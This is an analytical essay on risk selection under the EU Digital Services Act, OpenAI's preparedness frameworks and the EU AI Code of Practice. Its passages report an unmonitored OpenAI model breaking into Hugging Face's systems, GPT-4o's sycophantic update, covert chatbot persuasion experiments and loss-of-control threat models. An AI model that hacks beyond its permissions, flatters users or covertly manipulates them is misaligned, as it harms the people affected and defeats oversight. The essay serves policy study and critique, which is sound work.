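The coalition calls its analysis initial and high-level. It quotes passages with page numbers, so its claims are easy to check. But it did not classify every risk by a fixed scheme, so it has no count of design risks and content risks to support its main conclusion. Its members are also campaigners who want stricter rules.

Studies of later rounds found little change. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, covers three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, with a focus on fundamental rights. It found vague statements of risk and claims without evidence. ECNL's full analysis (2026) found the later reports better structured but saw no meaningful improvement in their content. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD compared the first two rounds on risks to elections and public debate and, according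 to Arning, also found no meaningful progress.

Platforms have added very little under the open half of the mixed list. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) examined the first two rounds of reports from social media platforms and found one notable addition to the four groups, Meta's category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, such as fraud. Watolla thinks even this arguably belongs in the groups the law already names. Other companies only divided the named groups into smaller parts. The four groups may be broad enough to cover everything, but the result is also consistent with the experiments in which people paid little attention to a category called "all other problems".

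Regulators publish their own overview each year. For the second one, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on assessments of 25 services, audits and outside research. The Board ranks harm to minors among the most prominent and recurrent risks, with addictive design as an example. It also explains that companies whose business depends on engagement may make design choices that aggravate such risks. But it attributes the observations about minors jointly to companies and civil society groups, so the overview does not show how many companies listed addictive design without prompting.

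Outside audits have been a weaker check than the law intended. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes Instagram's first report as almost word-for-word identical to Facebook's. Meta's auditor declined to judge most of the company's compliance with Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating it.

### No definition and no set method

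The platforms can fairly complain that the DSA neither defines systemic risk nor explains how to assess it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the DSA gives a non-exhaustive list instead of a single definition, whereas the AI Act defines the term, but for a different kind of risk. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which draws on reports from eight platforms, adds that regulators have issued no guidance on method. Each platform follows its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which share one.

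The results are hard to compare because the platforms rate risks differently. Watolla found that Snapchat grades severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rated illegal content as a medium risk before its safeguards and a low risk after them. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 and hate speech in tier 4 before safeguards, and both in tier 2 afterwards, but the ratings don't show whether tier 2 is a lower risk than Pinterest's "low".

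A commentary in Lawfare warns that companies honestly trying to comply remain exposed to selective or subjective enforcement. The digital rights group EFF worries that people could interpret the undefined risks so broadly that platforms remove a great deal of lawful speech. A company that does not know what regulators will count as a risk has some reason to delete too much.

Platforms need some freedom in how they assess risks. Wikipedia and TikTok are both very large platforms, but a method designed for one would miss most of what matters on the other. Some of the platforms' critics also want more direction, however. ECNL has asked the Commission to specify which data companies must disclose. The Board states that nothing in its overview is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. After three rounds of assessments, companies still have to rely on enforcement cases to learn much of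 what the law requires.

### TikTok Lite and the duty to assess before launch

The first case the Commission closed under the DSA concerned a reward scheme. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following accounts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the scheme's risks before launch, especially the risk that it would be addictive for children. It gave the company 24 hours to produce an assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline.

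TikTok replied that under-18s could not get the rewards and that it limited the amount of video-watching that earned points each day. When the Commission threatened to suspend the scheme, TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August 2024 it promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another scheme to get around that promise. The Commission made these commitments legally binding and closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

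TikTok's scheme was a favourable case for regulators because it paid people to keep watching, which made the link between design and overuse obvious, and because its launch gave the Commission a date by which an assessment should have existed. Infinite scroll and autoplay encourage overuse less openly, and they were already part of TikTok when the DSA's duties began to apply in 2023. There was no later launch to trigger an assessment of them, so any assessment depended on the yearly review.

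### Grok and the boundary of the service

The duty to assess before launch came up again with Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make sexualised pictures of children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

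In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's functions, including before introducing them. X said that month that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That response covers safeguards but doesn't establish whether X had made an assessment. The investigation was still under way in early December 2026, so the Commission had not decided whether X broke Article 34.

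The EU has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other breaches. Cook and Chan (2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*) report that regulators objected to its blue checkmarks, which they considered deceptive, among other things. The fine is a final decision, and X is challenging it in court with support from the US government.

According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual assessments mentioned Grok as a risk. Only the last two could have covered it, because the first dates from 2023, before Grok's release that November. According to the text on FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) page, Article 34 applies to a service "and its related systems". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, either of which the assessment should have covered.

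Unlike the harm from overuse, the harm from producing these pictures was quick and easy to recognise. X had even listed child sexual abuse material as a risk. In one assessment it described the problem as "highly adversarial" but rated the risk low because it considered its controls adequate. X left Grok out of the service it assessed, so it could miss a major source of the harm it had listed. A low rating can be reasonable for a service that only hosts what users upload but badly wrong for one that also generates pictures on request.

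Vergnolle's conclusion is one scholar's reading of the law, and the Commission may disagree. X's omission of Grok counts, for now, as unexplained under the four grades of evidence. X may have considered Grok a separate product, overlooked it, or preferred not to examine it.

### TikTok's addictive design

The European Commission's case against TikTok's main app, which about 170 million people in the EU use, is the clearest test of a named harm that develops slowly. The Commission opened the case in 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), it alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being. It argues that these features constantly reward people with something new, which encourages them to keep scrolling on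 "autopilot" and may lead to compulsive use.

The Commission says TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok can measure both from its own records, so it could hardly argue that the harm was too vague to study. But these indicators do not prove harm by themselves, since someone who opens TikTok 40 times a day may be answering messages from friends.

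The Commission also considered TikTok's existing measures ineffective, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to change the basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply before any decision. A month after announcing them, the Commission had not published the full text, so outsiders could not check whether TikTok had ignored the two indicators or had studied them and reached a different conclusion.

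In July the Commission issued separate preliminary findings on the settings of minors' accounts. A third set followed on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission) concerns "rabbit holes", in which the main feed responds to a user's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The Commission thinks this can damage mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the control it gives users over what they see. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

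### A harm on the list with little evidence behind its rating

The November case is unusual because TikTok had already listed the harm. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission accepts this but alleges that the company failed to analyse the risk properly or introduce suitable safeguards.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok's 2025 assessment called the harm "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepted that repeated viewing may affect well-being even when every video complies with its rules, and that its recommender system may contribute to extended use. In 2023, on the coalition's reading, TikTok had not directly acknowledged that its design contributed to overuse. The list therefore improved over two years, and the law's wording, campaigners' criticism and the Commission's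 investigation may all have contributed.

TikTok then placed Concentrated Content in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges. It rated the category as a whole, giving it medium-high severity and a "likely" probability, which made the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether TikTok thought rabbit holes were more or less serious than dangerous challenges, or whether its safeguards worked equally well against both.

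A more basic problem is that TikTok supported the lower rating, medium, by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes, "dispersion", deals with videos that TikTok permits. It spaces out similar videos that are acceptable singly but may do harm in a series. As Isola points out, nobody can tell from removal figures whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

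TikTok reported how many people had adopted the tools that users can switch on themselves, but adoption is weak evidence of reduced harm. Suppose 10 million teenagers each spend two hours a day on an app, and 2 million of them turn on a reminder that shortens their day's use by three minutes. The company could truthfully report that a fifth of teenagers use its safety tool, although teenagers' total time on the app has fallen only from 20 million hours a day to 19.9 million, or 0.5%.

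TikTok seems to have had the means to produce better evidence. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American boy who had watched a series of videos about sadness and suicide before taking his own life in February 2022. Such an experiment is ethically troubling, and US senators have demanded answers from TikTok about his death. But comparing a control group with other users is also the standard way to find out whether a safeguard reduces exposure. If TikTok kept the results, they would be far more relevant to its rating than a count of deleted videos.

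The Commission ran its own tests. Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They found dispersion ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The officials are keeping their exact methods secret so that platforms cannot design around the tests. This is sensible, but it also prevents other companies from using the same tests to check their own feeds, which makes the complaint about missing guidance more convincing.

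No authority has yet issued a final decision that TikTok's assessments were deficient. The coalition went further in 2025 and wrote that providers "appear to knowingly omit systemic risks". Its best evidence about TikTok comes from internal documents in an American lawsuit, which reportedly show that the screen-time tool had little effect on how long teenagers used the app. TikTok has said that the documents are outdated and taken out of context. Even at face value, they suggest that the company knew one of its safeguards was weak, not that it knowingly left a harm off its list, so the charge of strategic omission remains an inference.

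Lawmakers have started to propose rules that depend less on companies' own assessments. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement, such as how long someone watches a video, when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. A company could not avoid such a ban by rating the risk as medium. But because the ban would cover only sole reliance on engagement, a feed that gave a large weight to children's viewing time and a small one to their stated preferences might still comply.

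## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of tracked risks

In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed persuasion from its list of risks that could stop it from releasing a model. It published the criteria behind this decision but did not say which of them persuasion did not meet.

### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Staff were to rate each new model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

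OpenAI worried mainly that a model could produce persuasive material at almost no cost, when changing someone's mind usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast. It therefore defined the levels by comparing models with human persuaders.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI thought could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effects |
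| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an average person | Help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation states and theft of secrets |

OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, but the first worked example in the document was about persuasion. In this example, staff rate a new model's persuasion risk as high, so OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards reduce the rating to medium, and protects it from theft by foreign disinformation groups.

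The company also sketched possible tests. One would compare charity donations after model-written and human-written appeals. Another would measure whether long-term conversations with a digital "friend" changed political beliefs more when the friend was a model than when it was human.

OpenAI called its four categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". It gave "unknown unknowns" a separate row on its sample scorecard and made its Preparedness team responsible for finding new categories. The framework was therefore a mixed list, which named some risks and left room for others not yet identified.

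### The five tests in version 2

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability can be added only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

| Test | What OpenAI must be able to show | Harms likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Harms with many tangled causes |
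| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Harms that lack a benchmark |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the threshold for severe harm | Smaller harms, and harms other than death, injury or financial loss |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Old harms that AI makes slightly worse |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Slow harms that someone could still repair |

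Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had a similar financial threshold but referred only to "many individuals" being killed or severely harmed.

OpenAI also created Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the tests for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promised to keep studying these capabilities and to develop ways of measuring them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this second list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

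Persuasion is on neither list. Version 2 drops influence on the public at large but keeps other parts of the old category. The 2023 version counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access or information) as forms of persuasion. Version 2 includes them in two Research Categories, which cover models that carry out long attacks on their own or undermine the safeguards placed on them.

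OpenAI also removed the row for unknown unknowns. It still reviews its categories periodically, but no longer rates the danger from risks it has yet to identify. It is also unclear who looks for new risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the preparedness team's disbandment in July 2026, and that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

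In a note on persuasion, OpenAI said it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse such as covert influence campaigns. It thought many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and said it supported laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider these risks severe enough, but it did not confirm this.

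### Running persuasion through the tests

Persuasion probably passes the plausibility test, because OpenAI had described how a very persuasive model could affect elections or extract secrets. Its link to thousands of deaths is less direct. For example, a manipulated electorate might choose a government that starts a war, but that would also depend on many other people's decisions.

Whether persuasion counts as measurable depends on how strictly one reads the test. Researchers can measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to talk to a model or a human and comparing their opinions afterwards. OpenAI had also been rating its own models on persuasion, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent ones had already reached medium. But the test requires measurements that closely track the potential for *severe* harm, and a change of opinion in an experiment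 may be weak evidence of what happens in a national election.

Severity is a harder test to pass. Under OpenAI's definition, a stolen election is a severe harm only if it leads to enough death, injury or economic damage. Fraud is more likely to qualify. If persuasive models helped swindlers take $400 from each of 500 million people, the total would be $200 billion. OpenAI's threshold applies to the total rather than to each person's loss, so small losses to many people can count. But an assessor still has to add up the losses and believe that fraud on that scale is plausible.

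Persuasion could pass the "net new" test even though propaganda is ancient, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at the same scale or cost. Suppose a campaign wants a half-hour conversation with each of 10 million voters. Human canvassers at $20 an hour would cost $100 million, while a model at 5 cents per conversation would cost $500,000. These prices are invented, but this kind of gap is what worried OpenAI in 2023.

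The last test is the hardest for persuasion to meet. A gradual shift in opinion is not instantaneous, nor is it clearly irremediable, since people can change their minds again and voters can remove a government at the next election. A false report that causes panic the day before a vote would be more likely to meet the test.

This test excludes slow harms that somebody could repair, whether or not anybody does. Asbestos would probably still meet it, because nobody can remove the fibres from a person's lungs, even though the illness takes decades to develop. OpenAI's wording also implies that there is a moment when the outcome is "realized", and a harm that builds up over years may have no such moment.

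OpenAI therefore most likely removed persuasion because of its criteria for severity and irremediability. A lack of good measurements can't explain the removal by itself, because OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously.

### Why self-improvement stayed on the list

AI self-improvement means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model more capable. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated it as part of model autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI made it a separate category, describing the risk as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable".

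AI self-improvement easily passes the "net new" test, since no tool available in 2021 could do an AI researcher's job. But its causal path to severe harm is at least as indirect as persuasion's. Faster research leads to new capabilities, these arrive too quickly for people to oversee, humans lose control of an AI system, and severe harm follows. OpenAI called the acceleration "hard-to-track" and its harmful consequences "hard-to-predict".

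The high and critical thresholds are also indirect measures, because they concern the speed of research rather than how likely people are to lose control of the result. A model reaches the high level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

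If reaching the critical level can take months, self-improvement isn't instantaneous either, so it has to qualify as irremediable. That is defensible, because people who have lost control of a highly capable system may have no way to regain it, whereas people who have been misled can still vote, argue and read something else. But OpenAI accepted a long causal path and uncertain consequences for self-improvement. If it had done the same for persuasion, persuasion would have met the plausibility and severity tests much more easily. The criteria leave room for judgment, and OpenAI makes those judgments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

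### The case for a short list

Other developers select risks in a similar way. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published a report that used four features to pick out the risks these frameworks should cover:

- marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the danger that already exists;
- severity;
- credibility;
- velocity and irreversibility, meaning how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it.

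The Forum's features closely match OpenAI's four tests other than measurability, so they alone would not exclude a harm for lack of a benchmark.

The reasoning behind these criteria is that pre-release testing matters most when a harm can't be corrected after release. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone reacted, whereas a developer can correct a chatbot that gives slanted political answers. OpenAI wrote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that other safety work deals with lesser harms. The weakness in this reasoning is its assumption that somebody will notice a slow harm in time to correct it, which did not happen with asbestos.

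OpenAI's "net new" test compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each release. If each developer measured marginal risk only against the models already on sale, every new model would seem to add very little, just as every oil project seems to add very little to global emissions. OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announce the change, and it would have to stay more protective than the competitor.

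A short list with clear thresholds can prompt a company to act, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

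OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests confirmed the critical rating, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It released Astra on 3 September with extra safeguards, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

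The list was only one reason for these precautions. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited both events when it paused some training for two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Hacking was on the list throughout, so this failure resembles the Nimrod case, in which assessors listed the danger but underrated it.

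OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, but version 2 was still in force when Astra reached it. The company is now rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a third version as of early December 2026, although it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November.

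### Objections to the removal

Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts praised version 2 for its clearer risk categories and greater emphasis on emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

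OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels for all categories because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Critics objected that these levels gave people a scale for comparing models. The change matters more for persuasion than for the categories that stayed, because models had already reached medium on persuasion, and the next level would have blocked a release until safeguards lowered the rating. After April 2025, OpenAI no longer had to tell the public how close its models were to that level.

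OpenAI's answer that other policies cover persuasion is only partly convincing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the subject to the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse. These can stop a campaign that the company detects, but they do not require anyone to measure how persuasive a new model is before release, or set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must delay its release.

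The removal fits the second of the four grades of evidence, an omission explained by a stated criterion, although the explanation is incomplete because OpenAI did not say which test persuasion failed. The record so far does not justify calling the omission strategic. OpenAI had an interest in the change, which removed a possible obstacle to future releases, but it announced the decision openly, and no public document shows that its staff believed persuasion met the tests.

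### Harmful manipulation returns without levels

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", a risk named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and listed it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The category covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples.

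The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The single-incident condition makes it harder to count a diffuse harm. The fraud in the earlier example costs $200 billion, far above the new threshold, but it consists of 500 million separate thefts. An assessor could include it only by treating all the thefts as one incident or by relying on the definition's wider wording, which is not limited to these figures.

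OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks and describes three tiers of capability for each. The chapter on tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because manipulation is new as a systemic risk area. The legal category may be new, but the company had published a four-level scale for persuasion 29 months earlier. It also describes tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory.

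The missing tiers matter because OpenAI reviews them when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The company cannot sell a model with unacceptable risks until it adds enough safeguards, but it has not stated what level of manipulation risk would block a sale. The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

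OpenAI thinks the best way to address manipulation may be to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because a laboratory test can't show who will misuse a model, but the company may notice a network of accounts producing the same political message in its records. Monitoring is less suited to influence that has no campaign behind it. If a popular chatbot tended to favour one side of a debate in millions of ordinary conversations, a search for suspicious accounts wouldn't detect it.

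### Experiments on AI persuasion

Recent experiments give a mixed picture of the harm itself. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The fundraising experiment resembles the donation test that OpenAI had sketched in 2023.

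On OpenAI's old scale, a system that outperforms experts is clearly above medium, the level of typical human writing. Whether it rates high depends on what counts as a "country-wide change agent," the standard for that level. A skilled fundraiser can be very persuasive in conversation without changing a country, so the experiment does not settle the rating, but it does make it difficult to argue that persuasion is too vague to measure.

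Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined a slower kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

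This result is reassuring about hidden, gradual manipulation, and it gives OpenAI some support for leaving that danger off a list of catastrophes. But eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot, and views on an economic policy may be harder or easier to change than trust in a doctor or loyalty to a party. A shift of 1 point could also matter in a very close vote if it reached most of the electorate.

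Open persuasion in a single conversation was far more powerful than covert persuasion, and researchers can measure it quickly before a model goes on sale. This creates a problem for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A test before release would show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one, though it would not predict an election result.

### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

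Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, can also influence people without any attempt to change their minds. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model sometimes validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

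In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it could not measure them perfectly. That standard is looser than the measurability test OpenAI had adopted for catastrophic risks two weeks earlier, and it suits harms that people can recognise before a benchmark exists.

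Emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot, received more attention that autumn. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update the company made with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it.

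OpenAI also introduced a test of whether the model's replies break the company's rules on emotional dependence. Under these rules, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. In August 2026 OpenAI published its first dedicated safety tests for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes six such tests, one of them on emotional reliance, and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on all six. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take a break after long periods of use.

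These tests judge what the model writes in difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. The scores also do not measure what happens to people over time. A teenager could talk to ChatGPT for four hours every night and gradually stop seeing friends, even if every reply followed the rules. OpenAI would have to study users over months to detect this, as the digital "friend" test of 2023 would have done for political beliefs.

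Neither sycophancy nor emotional reliance is a Tracked or Research Category in the Preparedness Framework, or one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework. Under the May 2025 promise, either could still block a launch, but neither framework sets a level of either at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Outsiders therefore can't check whether either one should have stopped a release, the way they could with Astra's hacking ability.

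OpenAI has already built tests for emotional reliance, so the lack of a benchmark is becoming less of an obstacle to tracking it. But better measurements would not be enough to put it on the tracked list. Someone who depends on a chatbot can usually recover, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or enormous financial losses. Millions of people could become lonelier over several years without the harm counting as either irreversible or severe.

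## The EU code's four named risks and California's definition of catastrophe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess. Developers must also consider other risks, and the Code gives "public mental health" as an example. That could include growing loneliness among chatbot users, which OpenAI does not track as a severe risk. In September 2025, California passed a law that defines catastrophe by a closed list of events and a minimum amount of damage.

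### The law behind the Code

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced ones to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This is an open list, and the general test for it is in Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

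- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

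Foreseeability excludes fewer risks here than in Article 9, because a model's reach alone can make the impact significant. The capabilities condition excludes many more risks than foreseeability does.

The Code offers developers one way to comply with Article 55, but signing is voluntary and they may choose another. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to a warning reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the experts who led the drafting.

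### Measure 2.1, step by step

The procedure for listing risks is in Measure 2.1 of the final text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

1. *Compile candidates.* The developer lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. The developer must also take account of research, past incidents, and what it has learned from monitoring this model and similar ones.
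2. *Analyse them.* The developer examines the nature of each candidate and its sources. Sources include what a model can do, such as persuade people, its tendencies, such as bias, and its circumstances, such as the number of users.
3. *Decide which are systemic.* The developer makes this decision on the basis of its analysis.
4. *Add the four specified risks.* These go on the list whatever the developer decided about the others. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

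For each risk on the resulting list, the developer must write scenarios, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not release the model. These requirements don't apply to candidate risks that the developer rejects in the third step.

The five types should help developers remember risks they would otherwise forget, as category names did for participants in the experiments by Bond, Carlson and Keeney. But listing a possible risk places little burden on a developer. The heavier burden begins when the developer accepts that the risk is systemic, and the Code leaves that judgment to the developer.

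### Public mental health as a candidate

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a more natural voice and a longer memory than earlier ones. Its staff suspect that some people who talk to the model for hours every day will gradually withdraw from their friends. They can easily list this as a candidate risk, because public mental health is one of the appendix's examples. The Code also suggests ways of gathering information that suit the subject well, including surveys and interviews with vulnerable people.

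The staff then compare the harm with three "essential" characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), and six "contributing" ones. This table gives one plausible set of answers.

| Characteristic | Role | Does gradual withdrawal have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Open to dispute |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Yes, if many people use the model |
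| Can spread along the value chain | Essential | Yes, through companion apps built on the model |
| Grows with capability | Contributing | Probably |
| Grows with reach | Contributing | Yes |
| Happens fast | Contributing | No |
| Sets off other risks | Contributing | Possibly |
| Hard to reverse | Contributing | For some users |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Contributing | No |

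Under the EU Code, slowness counts against including a harm but does not disqualify it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, requires a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable. The Code also defines hard-to-reverse harm more broadly, to include changes that people could repair only with extraordinary effort, resources or time. But it does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one carries. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure and come to opposite conclusions if one gave most weight to speed and the other to reach.

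It is harder to decide whether withdrawal is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that it isn't, because people also become attached to much older and weaker chatbots, or equally that it is, because the new voice and memory are what keep people talking.

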